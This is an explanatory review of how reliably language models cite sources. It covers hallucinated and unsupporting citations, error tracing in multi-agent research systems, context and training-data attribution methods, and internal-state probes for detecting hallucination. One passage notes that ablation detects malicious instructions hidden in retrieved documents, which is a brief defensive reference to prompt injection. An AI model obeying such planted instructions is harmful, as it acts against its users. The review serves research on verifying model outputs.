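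Searching the web doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected links from ten commercial systems that could search, including two deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The researchers tried to open each link and, if it failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a failed link as stale if it had an archived copy, because the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

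Hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% of the total for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent. With stale links included, the range was 5.4% to 18.5%. For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results. By contrast, about two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked.

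Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but some links they counted as hallucinated may have led to real pages that the archive never saved. The ten systems are also now old. The researchers tested somewhat newer models on a separate set of expert questions, where 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't open. On questions about health and medicine, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 17.4%.

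Invented sources seem to be rarer when models search databases of papers. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), three open-weight models answered unsolved biomedical questions using tools that search such databases. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations they produced had identifiers that didn't exist. Most of the nonexistent identifiers that Jeong describes came from GLM-5.1, which sometimes wrote clinical trial numbers from memory. Jeong's first count of nonexistent identifiers was more than ten times too high, because the databases had temporarily refused some requests and the software recorded those papers as missing. Anyone who builds an automatic check could easily make the same mistake.

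Broken links are also the easiest failure to fix, since a program can test a link without interpreting the text. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small tool that opens links and searches the archive, and let the models correct their own citations. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the smaller GPT-5 nano, 7.5% remained broken because the model called the tool but then repeated the same bad links.

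These results exclude the 10% to 20% of links that the tool could not classify, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Working links are much more common than supported claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program extracted each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. It checked whether the link worked, and then an LLM judge decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for seven of the 11 commercial models:

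| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but support scores ranged from 39% to 77%. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. The three open models produced a properly cited report for only 17% to 40% of queries, and their support scores were between 24% and 51%. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, so current rates may differ.

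The support scores are probably lower than a careful reader would give. The judge compared each sentence with one cited page at a time, so the sentence about the 1903 prize in the Curie answer would probably fail against each of its two sources, even though together they support it. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often use one citation for a whole passage, but when the citation belongs only to the last sentence, the earlier ones may fail because they are checked against a source that wasn't cited for them.

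Onweller and colleagues state that the relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words, but they don't say whether the same limit applied to the factual judge. If it did, that judge would have marked a claim as unsupported whenever the evidence came later in the page, which would be common with long documents. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it but did not report how often they agreed with it.

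The number of queries is also unclear. The paper gives 130, but the share of queries for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 16.7%. No whole number out of 130 gives those percentages, so the comparison may rest on 30 queries per model. These problems probably do not explain the whole gap between relevance and support, but the exact scores and the ranking of models with similar scores deserve little weight.

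Jeong's audit found fewer unsupported citations, partly because it had a separate category for partial support. An LLM judge, given the title and abstract of each real paper, rated 37.4% of 4,649 citations as fully supporting their claims, 46.7% as partly supporting them and 15.9% as not supporting them. The same verdicts could therefore give an unsupported rate of 16% or 63%, depending on whether partial support counts as support.

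In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and cited a paper by its number in the PubMed database. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the right trial in its text, but the PubMed number belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The answer would have passed both a test of factuality and a test that only checked whether the cited paper existed.

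The 15.9% rate depends on the judge, GLM-5.1, which was also one of the three models tested. With a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, the rate was 10.6%. Reading only abstracts could have inflated the rate, but it was 16.1% when a judge read the full text of 149 papers. People without medical training flagged fewer citations than the LLM judges and agreed with them only modestly, and Jeong had not yet compared the verdicts with those of medical experts. Papers that didn't support the text seem to have been far more common than invented ones, but it seems unsafe to rely on any single percentage.

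Jeong also found this problem in the benchmark's own reference answers, which a language model had written. Nearly all their citations led to real papers, but about 74% of the roughly 360 that Jeong checked did not support the claims they were attached to. Jeong therefore did not use the reference answers as an answer key. Training a model to reproduce citations like these would teach it to cite the wrong papers.

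### More searching and weaker support

Onweller and colleagues tested whether a model that searches more also cites better. They varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, that two models could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
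| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was 42 percentage points, which the paper writes as 42%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who checked only those would have missed the decline.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up which page each fact came from. This is plausible, but their scoring method could also have contributed. Their judge compared each sentence with one page at a time, and a model with more sources can write more sentences that combine several pages, which a single page may not fully support. Scoring each sentence in the same reports against all its sources together would help separate the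 two explanations.

The paper also doesn't report how many citations it scored at each depth. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 are all consistent with samples of fewer than 50 citations. With samples that small, each figure would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and the differences between neighboring rows could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's overall decline is too large to dismiss as sampling error, though its last drop, from 37% to 17%, comes from a single setting.

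### Finding the agent that introduced an error

A deep research system often consists of several agents, each a model with its own instructions. A searcher finds pages and extracts or summarizes passages, a researcher turns them into notes, and an orchestrator combines the notes into a report. Any of these agents can introduce an error, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying which one did.

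Their method starts with a sentence in the final report whose citations don't support it. An LLM judge compares the sentence with what the orchestrator received from the other agents, and looks for one of four errors:

- **Hallucination:** the orchestrator's inputs don't fully support the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of material that had no citation.
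- **Uncited output:** the inputs had citations, but the orchestrator left them out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the orchestrator kept some of the citations but not all that the sentence needs.

If the judge finds none of these, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the test there. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original document. The method requires a log of everything the agents passed to one another, but not access to any model's probabilities or hidden states. The system's developer has this log, but a user of a commercial research product normally doesn't.

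Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to 20 queries in each of the three top-ranked open-source systems on a deep research leaderboard:

| System | Citation recall of final reports | Errors that arose at the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of a source, which is useless to a reader who can't see them. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and its errors were mostly hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

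In separate tests of AI-Q's agents, 70.8% of the researcher's sentences contained errors, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Many of the researcher's errors may never have reached the final report, but the tracing method could also miss some because it works backward from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher misstated a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method would count only the orchestrator's mistake. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors for which the orchestrator made the last mistake, and fixing the orchestrator alone might expose earlier ones.

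To check the judge, two people independently labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated method matched the human labels for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. Because the method and the people disagreed on about one label in four, small differences between error types mean little, but mislabeling alone would less easily explain the orchestrator's large share of AI-Q's errors.

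The results suggested two simple changes to AI-Q. Passages that the searcher had copied from single documents contained errors only 3.8% of the time, so the researchers gave these to the orchestrator in place of the researcher's notes. Separately, they added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt not to use information without citations. They tested each change on 50 queries:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
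|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| With copied passages instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Both changes raised recall by about five percentage points without noticeably changing the reports' overall quality, but each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be partly or wholly due to chance. The changes are still worth trying because they alter only what the orchestrator reads, which requires only black-box access to the models. Even with them, about three in ten sentences that needed support didn't get it from their citations.

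## Tracing an answer to the prompt and to the training data

A cited source can support a sentence that the model would have written without that source. Suppose a user gives a model a museum page about Apollo 11 and asks when people first walked on the Moon. The model answers "1969" and cites the page, which gives that year. The citation is correct, but the model probably learned the year in training and might have given the same answer without the page.

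Comparing the answer with the page can't show whether the model used the page or relied on its training, because the answer matches the page either way. To find the cause, someone has to change the model's input and see whether the answer changes, or estimate what such a change would do. For example, the user could change the year on the page from 1969 to 1971 and ask again. If the model now answers 1971, it used the page, but if it still answers 1969, it relied on its training.

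The difference matters little to a reader who only wants to know the year, because the museum page is good evidence either way. It matters more to someone who needs the model to follow the documents it is given. If a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a model trained on the old policy may still give customers the 30-day figure, even with the new policy in its prompt.

### Cited passages that the model did not use

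Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this kind of test on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 800 questions, with five retrieved passages for each. When a number, such as a year, appeared in both the answer and the passages, the researchers replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify kept the original number, which suggests that these answers came from memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

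These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the numbers. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false year was 2 to 5 years from the real one and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away, though in some of these cases it may have rejected the false year as implausible. An earlier version of the test left the passages' titles unchanged, so models could still read the true year there, which roughly doubled the rates. Users should therefore choose a plausible false value and change every copy of the true one. The test requires only black-box access to the model and control over the documents.

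Entailment tests did no better than guessing at identifying which answers came from memory, with an AUROC of 45% to 55%. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the test has no mismatch to detect. This is true in normal use, but in one of their checks, none of the passages cited for 35 answers from memory contained the number in the answer, because the researchers had replaced it, and the entailment model still missed the mismatch. The poor result is therefore probably due in part to a weak entailment model.

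### Removing parts of the prompt at random

Changing a number in the prompt tests whether the answer depends on that one fact. To find out which of many passages influenced an answer, researchers usually remove passages and measure the effect, a method called ablation. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used version in *ContextCite*.

Their method first splits the documents in the prompt into sources, which can be passages or single sentences. It then removes about half of the sources at random and computes the probability that the model would still give its original answer. It repeats this with different random selections, at least 32 times in their tests. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the answer's probability from the sources that remain:

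ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of the original answer, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* is kept in the prompt and 0 if it is removed. The weight *w*ᵢ is the source's attribution score, and *b* is the predicted value with no sources. The left side is the log-odds of the answer rather than its probability because the right side can take any value, while a probability must be between 0 and 1.

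The fitting procedure, called Lasso, also penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. This suits prompts where only a few sources matter, and it lets the method work with fewer trials than there are sources. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite in two ways. First, they removed the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the answer's log probability fell. Second, they calculated the linear datamodeling score by removing random sets of sources, using the attribution scores to predict the effects, and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. A correlation of 1 means that the scores put the effects in the right order, and 0 means that they don't help predict the order. On two open models and three datasets, ContextCite with 32 trials matched or beat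 every alternative tested, including removing sources one at a time.

Ablation can also identify a sentence that the model misread, and it can expose tampering. In experiments with malicious instructions hidden in the documents, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The method needs the probability of one fixed answer under many versions of the prompt. An interface that returns probabilities only for text the model has just written may not provide this, because the model may write a different answer when some sources are removed from the prompt. With black-box access, a user can ask the question several times for each version of the prompt and count how often the model gives the original answer. Collecting ten answers for each of 32 versions takes 320 requests.

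### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose a prompt contains three passages. A museum page and an encyclopedia entry both give 1969 as the year of the first Moon walk, and a NASA fact sheet doesn't mention it. The model gives "1969" a probability of 95% if it has at least one of the first two passages and 5% if it has neither.

Removing the passages one at a time suggests that none of them matters, because the model can still read the year in either the museum page or the encyclopedia entry when the other is missing. ContextCite avoids this problem because it sometimes removes both. With only three passages, it can try all eight combinations. The log-odds are 2.94 at a probability of 95% and −2.94 at 5%. They are 2.94 in all four combinations that include the museum page. In the other four, they are 2.94 twice and −2.94 twice, for an average of 0. Ignoring the Lasso penalty, the museum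 page's weight is the difference between these averages, or 2.94.

| Passage | Drop in log-odds when removed alone | Weight from all eight combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Museum page | 0 | 2.94 |
| Encyclopedia entry | 0 | 2.94 |
| NASA fact sheet | 0 | 0 |

The equal weights correctly show that either passage can supply the year, but they don't show which one the model used. The linear model also assumes that each passage has a separate effect, so it predicts a probability of 81% with only one of the two passages, while the true probability is 95%.

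Long documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about reports, financial filings and other long PDFs. In about one question in five, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location that the benchmark listed as its source. For these questions, the researchers hid the listed location from four models, then hid every known copy as well. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed location was hidden, but not when the copies were hidden too. A test that hid only the listed location would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the document.

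Those figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model. With every known copy hidden, GPT-6.1 Sol still got 53% of the questions right, perhaps because it had learned the answers in training or guessed them, or because other copies remained.

Knowledge from training can act as another copy of the fact that a user can't remove. This may be why ablation is poor at identifying answers from memory. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, ContextCite identified such answers with an AUROC of 51% on Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the documents worked better, with an average AUROC of 79% across the six models. But this comparison mainly detects whether the model knew the number, not whether it used that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could give the number without any documents in 220 cases, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of them.

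### Attention and gradients

Ablation runs the model dozens of times for each answer. White-box access provides two signals that require less computation: attention weights, which the model computes anyway, and gradients of the answer's probability, which take one additional pass through the model. Neither directly measures how removing a passage would change the answer.

The simplest attention method averages over all of a model's heads, the many separate attention mechanisms in each layer, and is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, it did nearly as well as ablation on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found that different open models had very similar attention patterns, but that one model's attention typically explained less than 1% of the variation in how removing sentences affected another model's answers.

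In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) present AT2, which learns a weight for each attention head and scores a source by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. AT2 did about as well as ContextCite with many ablations, and consistently beat average attention and gradients. It can also trace a reasoning model's final answer to sentences in its written reasoning. After the weights are learned, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as running the model once. But learning them takes 64,000 runs of the model (32 ablations for each of 2,000 examples), so a user with only a few answers to check would do better with ablation.

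The choice of test also affects which method looks best. One kind of test removes the text a method selects and checks whether the answer gets worse. Another keeps only that text and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that these tests reveal different kinds of evidence. Some methods find a small set of words that is enough to produce the answer, while others find a broader set whose removal makes the answer worse.

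### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Users of closed models can't read attention or gradients, but they could run the same prompt through an open model and assume the closed one relied on the same passages. Chlenski and colleagues tested this idea with 11 models on yes-or-no questions about short texts. They removed each sentence in turn and measured the change in the log-odds of the answer.

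In comparisons of an open model with a closed one, one model's log-odds typically explained 67% of the variation in the other's. The effects of removing a sentence matched less closely, with one model's explaining only 40% of the variation in the other's. Two models can therefore give the same answer for different reasons. Separating questions by their correct answer narrowed the gap between the two figures, and the gap reversed when both models were right. Still, 40% is too low to rely on one model to explain a single answer from the other.

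The closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they couldn't get log probabilities from them. A small open model may be an even worse substitute. *AttriBoT* (2024), which presents faster ways to remove sources one at a time, reports that smaller stand-in models produced less faithful attributions.

### Influence functions

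Training data can also cause an answer. Measuring a training example's influence directly means retraining the model without it. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so researchers estimate the influence instead.

Most estimates build on the influence function, which comes from statistical work in the 1970s. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write it this way for a training document *d* and a question with its answer, *q*:

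influence(*d*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

The loss, *L*, is low when the model gives a text high probability. Its gradient on the training document, ∇*L*(*d*), has one number for each of the model's weights and shows how training on the document would change those weights. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of the training loss's second derivatives, which describe how each part of the gradient changes when each weight changes.

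Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse of *H* estimates how far the weights would move if the document counted slightly more or less in training. Multiplying the result by ∇*L*(*q*), the gradient of the loss on the answer, converts that movement into a change in the answer's loss. The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive total means that the document made the answer more likely.

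In a model with a single weight, each term is one number. If the two gradients are 0.6 and 0.5 and the second derivative is 2, the influence is 0.6 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.15. Removing the document from a training set of 1,000 would raise the answer's loss by about 0.15 / 1,000 = 0.00015. If the gradients had opposite signs, removing the document would lower the loss.

### Approximations for large models

The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. Each training example also has its own gradient, with 7 billion entries. EK-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a product of smaller tables. TRAK uses random projections to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. TracIn leaves out the Hessian and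 adds up the products of the gradients at several points in training.

These methods now run on large models, but not on training sets close to full size. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used four graphics processors to run three gradient-based methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, but each run scored only 512 short training sequences. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report that influence functions took 1,161 seconds for 1,000 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would take about 13 days.

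The influence function also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that this rarely holds for modern models. They study methods that instead follow the recorded sequence of training updates. Existing versions of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but most developers now use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

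Deng and colleagues checked the estimates by leaving an example out of one training update, continuing training and measuring how much the final loss changed. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, and from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. So even the corrected estimates can be poor at high learning rates, when each update changes the weights a lot.

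### Working backward from the answer

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, estimate how training on the answer would affect each training passage, instead of how each passage affected the answer. Their method makes two copies of the model. It trains one for ten small steps to make the answer more likely, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. Then it computes the loss of each training passage *x* under both copies:

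influence(*x*) = |*ℓ*(*x*, *θ*₋) − *ℓ*(*x*, *θ*₊)|

Here *θ*₋ is the weights of the copy trained toward the answer, and *θ*₊ is the weights of the copy trained away from it. If the answer is about Paris, a training passage about the city might have a loss of 2.1 under one copy and 2.6 under the other, for a score of 0.5. A recipe might have losses of 3.00 and 3.01, for a score of 0.01. The method assumes that the passages whose losses change most when the model is trained on the answer are also the ones that most influenced the answer.

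This avoids computing a separate gradient for every training passage, but it requires running both copies over the whole training set for each answer. Berdoz and colleagues tested it on two small models they had trained, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of literary texts.

To compare methods, the researchers trained the original model for one more step on each method's top-ranked passages and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. The new method's top ten Wikipedia passages changed it by 78%, compared with 57% for passages chosen by BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, and 9% for random passages. This measure probably favors the new method, because both rely on the effects of a little extra training. In a fairer check, the researchers removed the top passages and retrained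 the model from scratch. The answer's loss rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by other methods, but they tried this with only four answers.

### Searching the training data for the same words

Another approach is to search the training data for word-for-word matches with parts of the answer. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025 to do this for its OLMo models, whose training data are public. The tool shows the user documents that contain the matching text.

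A match proves that the wording was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. The phrase "the first person to walk on the Moon" probably appears in thousands of documents, and removing any one of them would be unlikely to change what the model writes. The model could also have learned a fact from documents that word it differently, which an exact search would miss. Matching is useful for finding copied text or checking whether a false claim appeared in the training data. It requires the training data, but only black-box access to the model.

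### Tests with known sources and retrained models

Researchers can test a training data attribution method with the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well the method's scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. They can also use fact tracing, which tests whether the method ranks documents that state a fact above those that don't.

Yu and colleagues tested fact tracing under controlled conditions by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to less than 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. When they added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK's share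 fell almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the functions had unique names.

The researchers traced much of the failure to how the standard methods score documents. The methods average scores over a whole document, although only a few tokens may carry the fact, and they use a loss whose gradient shrinks as the token's probability rises. For a token with probability *p*, this gradient is 1 − *p* times that of an alternative loss, −ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so a token with a probability of 0.99 counts for only a hundredth as much. Switching to the alternative and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

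The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. The researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy on the facts fell. It fell by 40% with the new loss and 8% with the old one.

Kowal and colleagues point out that high influence scores often go to examples that merely resemble the wording of the answer. They therefore replace the gradient for a particular answer with the gradient for a concept, such as "evil", which they represent as a direction in the model's hidden states. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on half-harmful data, removed the highest-scoring examples and trained it again. An LLM judge rated the new model's behavior as less "evil", and their method worked better than the alternatives on all four datasets. A much simpler score, based on how closely an example's hidden state matches the concept's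 direction, was 20 times faster to compute and often worked about as well as influence functions. Both approaches suit a developer investigating a general tendency better than someone tracing a single fact.

### Estimating influence without access to the model

Someone without the model's weights can train another model on the same data and calculate the scores from that proxy instead. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies five settings. In the table, an architecture family is a general design, such as the transformer used in most language models.

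| What the outsider has | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Architecture family, and permission to query the model | Train a similar model, with the option of training it to imitate the target's outputs |
| Architecture family only | Train a similar model |
| Permission to query the model only | Guess an architecture and train a proxy, with the option of imitation |
| No information about the model | Guess an architecture and train a proxy |
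| Full design, but not enough computing power to train it | Use an untrained model, or one without the final fine-tuning |

On text, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 as the target. A proxy with the same design had a linear datamodeling score of 0.169, compared with 0.165 for one with two-thirds as many parameters and 0.104 for one with 3% as many. The smaller proxies kept much of the full-sized one's accuracy, but even that was low. Training the proxies to imitate the target made almost no difference. Using GPT-2 without fine-tuning it on the target's data worked about as well as using the fine-tuned version.

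The researchers conclude that attribution works if the proxy belongs to the same architecture family as the target model and fails otherwise. But they tested mismatched designs only on an image classifier, ResNet-9, so the experiments don't show what happens when two language models have different designs. In the ResNet-9 test, a proxy with the same design as the target scored 0.32, a plain convolutional network 0.14 and logistic regression 0.05. ResNet-18 scored only 0.10 even though it belongs to the same broad family as the target, so knowing the family may not be enough.

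All five settings assume that the outsider has the training data. Zhang and colleagues point to laws that increase disclosure, but the EU's AI Act requires only a summary of the data, which isn't enough to score individual documents. A customer who has fine-tuned a closed model has the fine-tuning examples and could estimate their influence with a proxy. If the answer came from the model's original training, the customer couldn't trace it unless the developer had designed the model to expose its sources.

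## Detecting hallucination from a model's internal activity

Anyone who has a model's weights can train a probe, a small classifier that checks the model's hidden states for signs of error. Once trained, a probe needs no reference documents or multiple answers to the same question. It adds almost no computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. It can also score an answer while the model is still generating it.

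### How a linear probe works

To make a probe, a developer collects a model's answers to many questions and labels each one as correct or hallucinated. The developer then runs the answers through the model and saves a hidden state for each, often the one for the last token at a middle layer. Finally, software fits one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant. For a new hidden state *h*, the probe's output is:

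*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is the constant, and the dot again means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The sigmoid function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which is the estimated risk of hallucination.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the fitted weights were 1.5 and −2, with a constant of −0.5. A hidden state of (1.2, 0.4) gives 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, which is the risk. A hidden state of (0.2, 0.9) gives 0.3 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −2, for a risk of 0.12. The hidden states with a risk of exactly 0.5 form a straight line on a graph, which is why this kind of probe is called linear.

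A hidden state has about 4,000 numbers in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A classifier with that many weights can fit a limited set of training answers by chance, so developers usually add a penalty for large weights.

Most of the useful signal may lie along a single direction in the model's hidden states. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of correct answers from the average for hallucinated ones. An answer's position along this direction alone gave an AUROC of 83.4%, averaged over three models and three datasets. Removing the direction reduced detection to chance. A linear probe that used the full hidden state, with a penalty on large weights, reached 95.2%.

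However, the models had only read these right and wrong answers, which came ready-made from the datasets. In a small test on answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote itself, the direction found with ready-made answers had an AUROC of 47.7%. The 95.2% is therefore weak evidence of how well the same probe would detect a model's own mistakes.

### Probes that need different labels

Labeling thousands of answers is the most expensive part of making a probe, and several methods try to avoid it.

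| Method | What it uses | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Hidden state of one statement | True or false for each training statement |
| Contrast-consistent search | Hidden states of a statement and its opposite | None |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of several answers to one question | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden state for one answer | Semantic entropy, computed beforehand from repeated answers |

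SAPLMA, introduced by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell in 2023, is a supervised probe that uses a small neural network instead of a single set of weights.

Contrast-consistent search relies on the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. Software looks for probe weights that give the two statements probabilities adding up to 1, while avoiding the useless solution of 50% for everything. Other properties, such as being widely believed, also fit exactly one statement in each pair, so the software could find a probe for popular opinion instead of truth. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) notes that other researchers have argued on conceptual grounds that some early probing methods cannot succeed.

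EigenScore samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states are spread by averaging the logarithms of their variances along separate directions. Variances of 1.0 and 0.5 give −0.35, and variances of 0.1 and 0.05 give −2.65, so the second set of answers looks less likely to be hallucinated. Like semantic entropy, EigenScore misses errors that a model makes every time.

A semantic entropy probe has the same weakness, because its training labels mark repeated errors as safe. But it needs repeated sampling only during training. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes these probes as competitive with repeated sampling but less accurate.

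Lee and colleagues tested several methods on the same ready-made answers. SAPLMA scored 91.9%, EigenScore 56.5% and contrast-consistent search 53.7%. The test was probably unfair to EigenScore, which depends on variation among a model's own answers. Still, the true-or-false labels that SAPLMA trains on seem worth the effort of collecting.

### Flagging invented names and dates

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, so one score for the whole text isn't much help. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score every token and focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity is easier to mark than a claim because it occupies a definite stretch of text.

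Researchers had several open models write long answers to requests for facts about science, famous people, court cases and other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then picked out the entities in the answers and labeled each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

These labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia, the labeling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities left unchanged. The training data probably includes some true but obscure facts labeled as hallucinations.

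The probe reads a layer near the end of the model and gives each token a risk score. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Only some of the tokens in a marked phrase may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so training gradually shifts from scoring all the tokens in the phrase to scoring only the riskiest one.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 87%, compared with 71% for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A second probe, trained together with small add-on weights inside the model (LoRA adapters), reached 90%. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the second probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. In an answer with 45 supported entities and 5 hallucinated ones, it would catch three or four of the hallucinated entities and wrongly flag four or five of the supported ones, so about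 half its warnings would be false.

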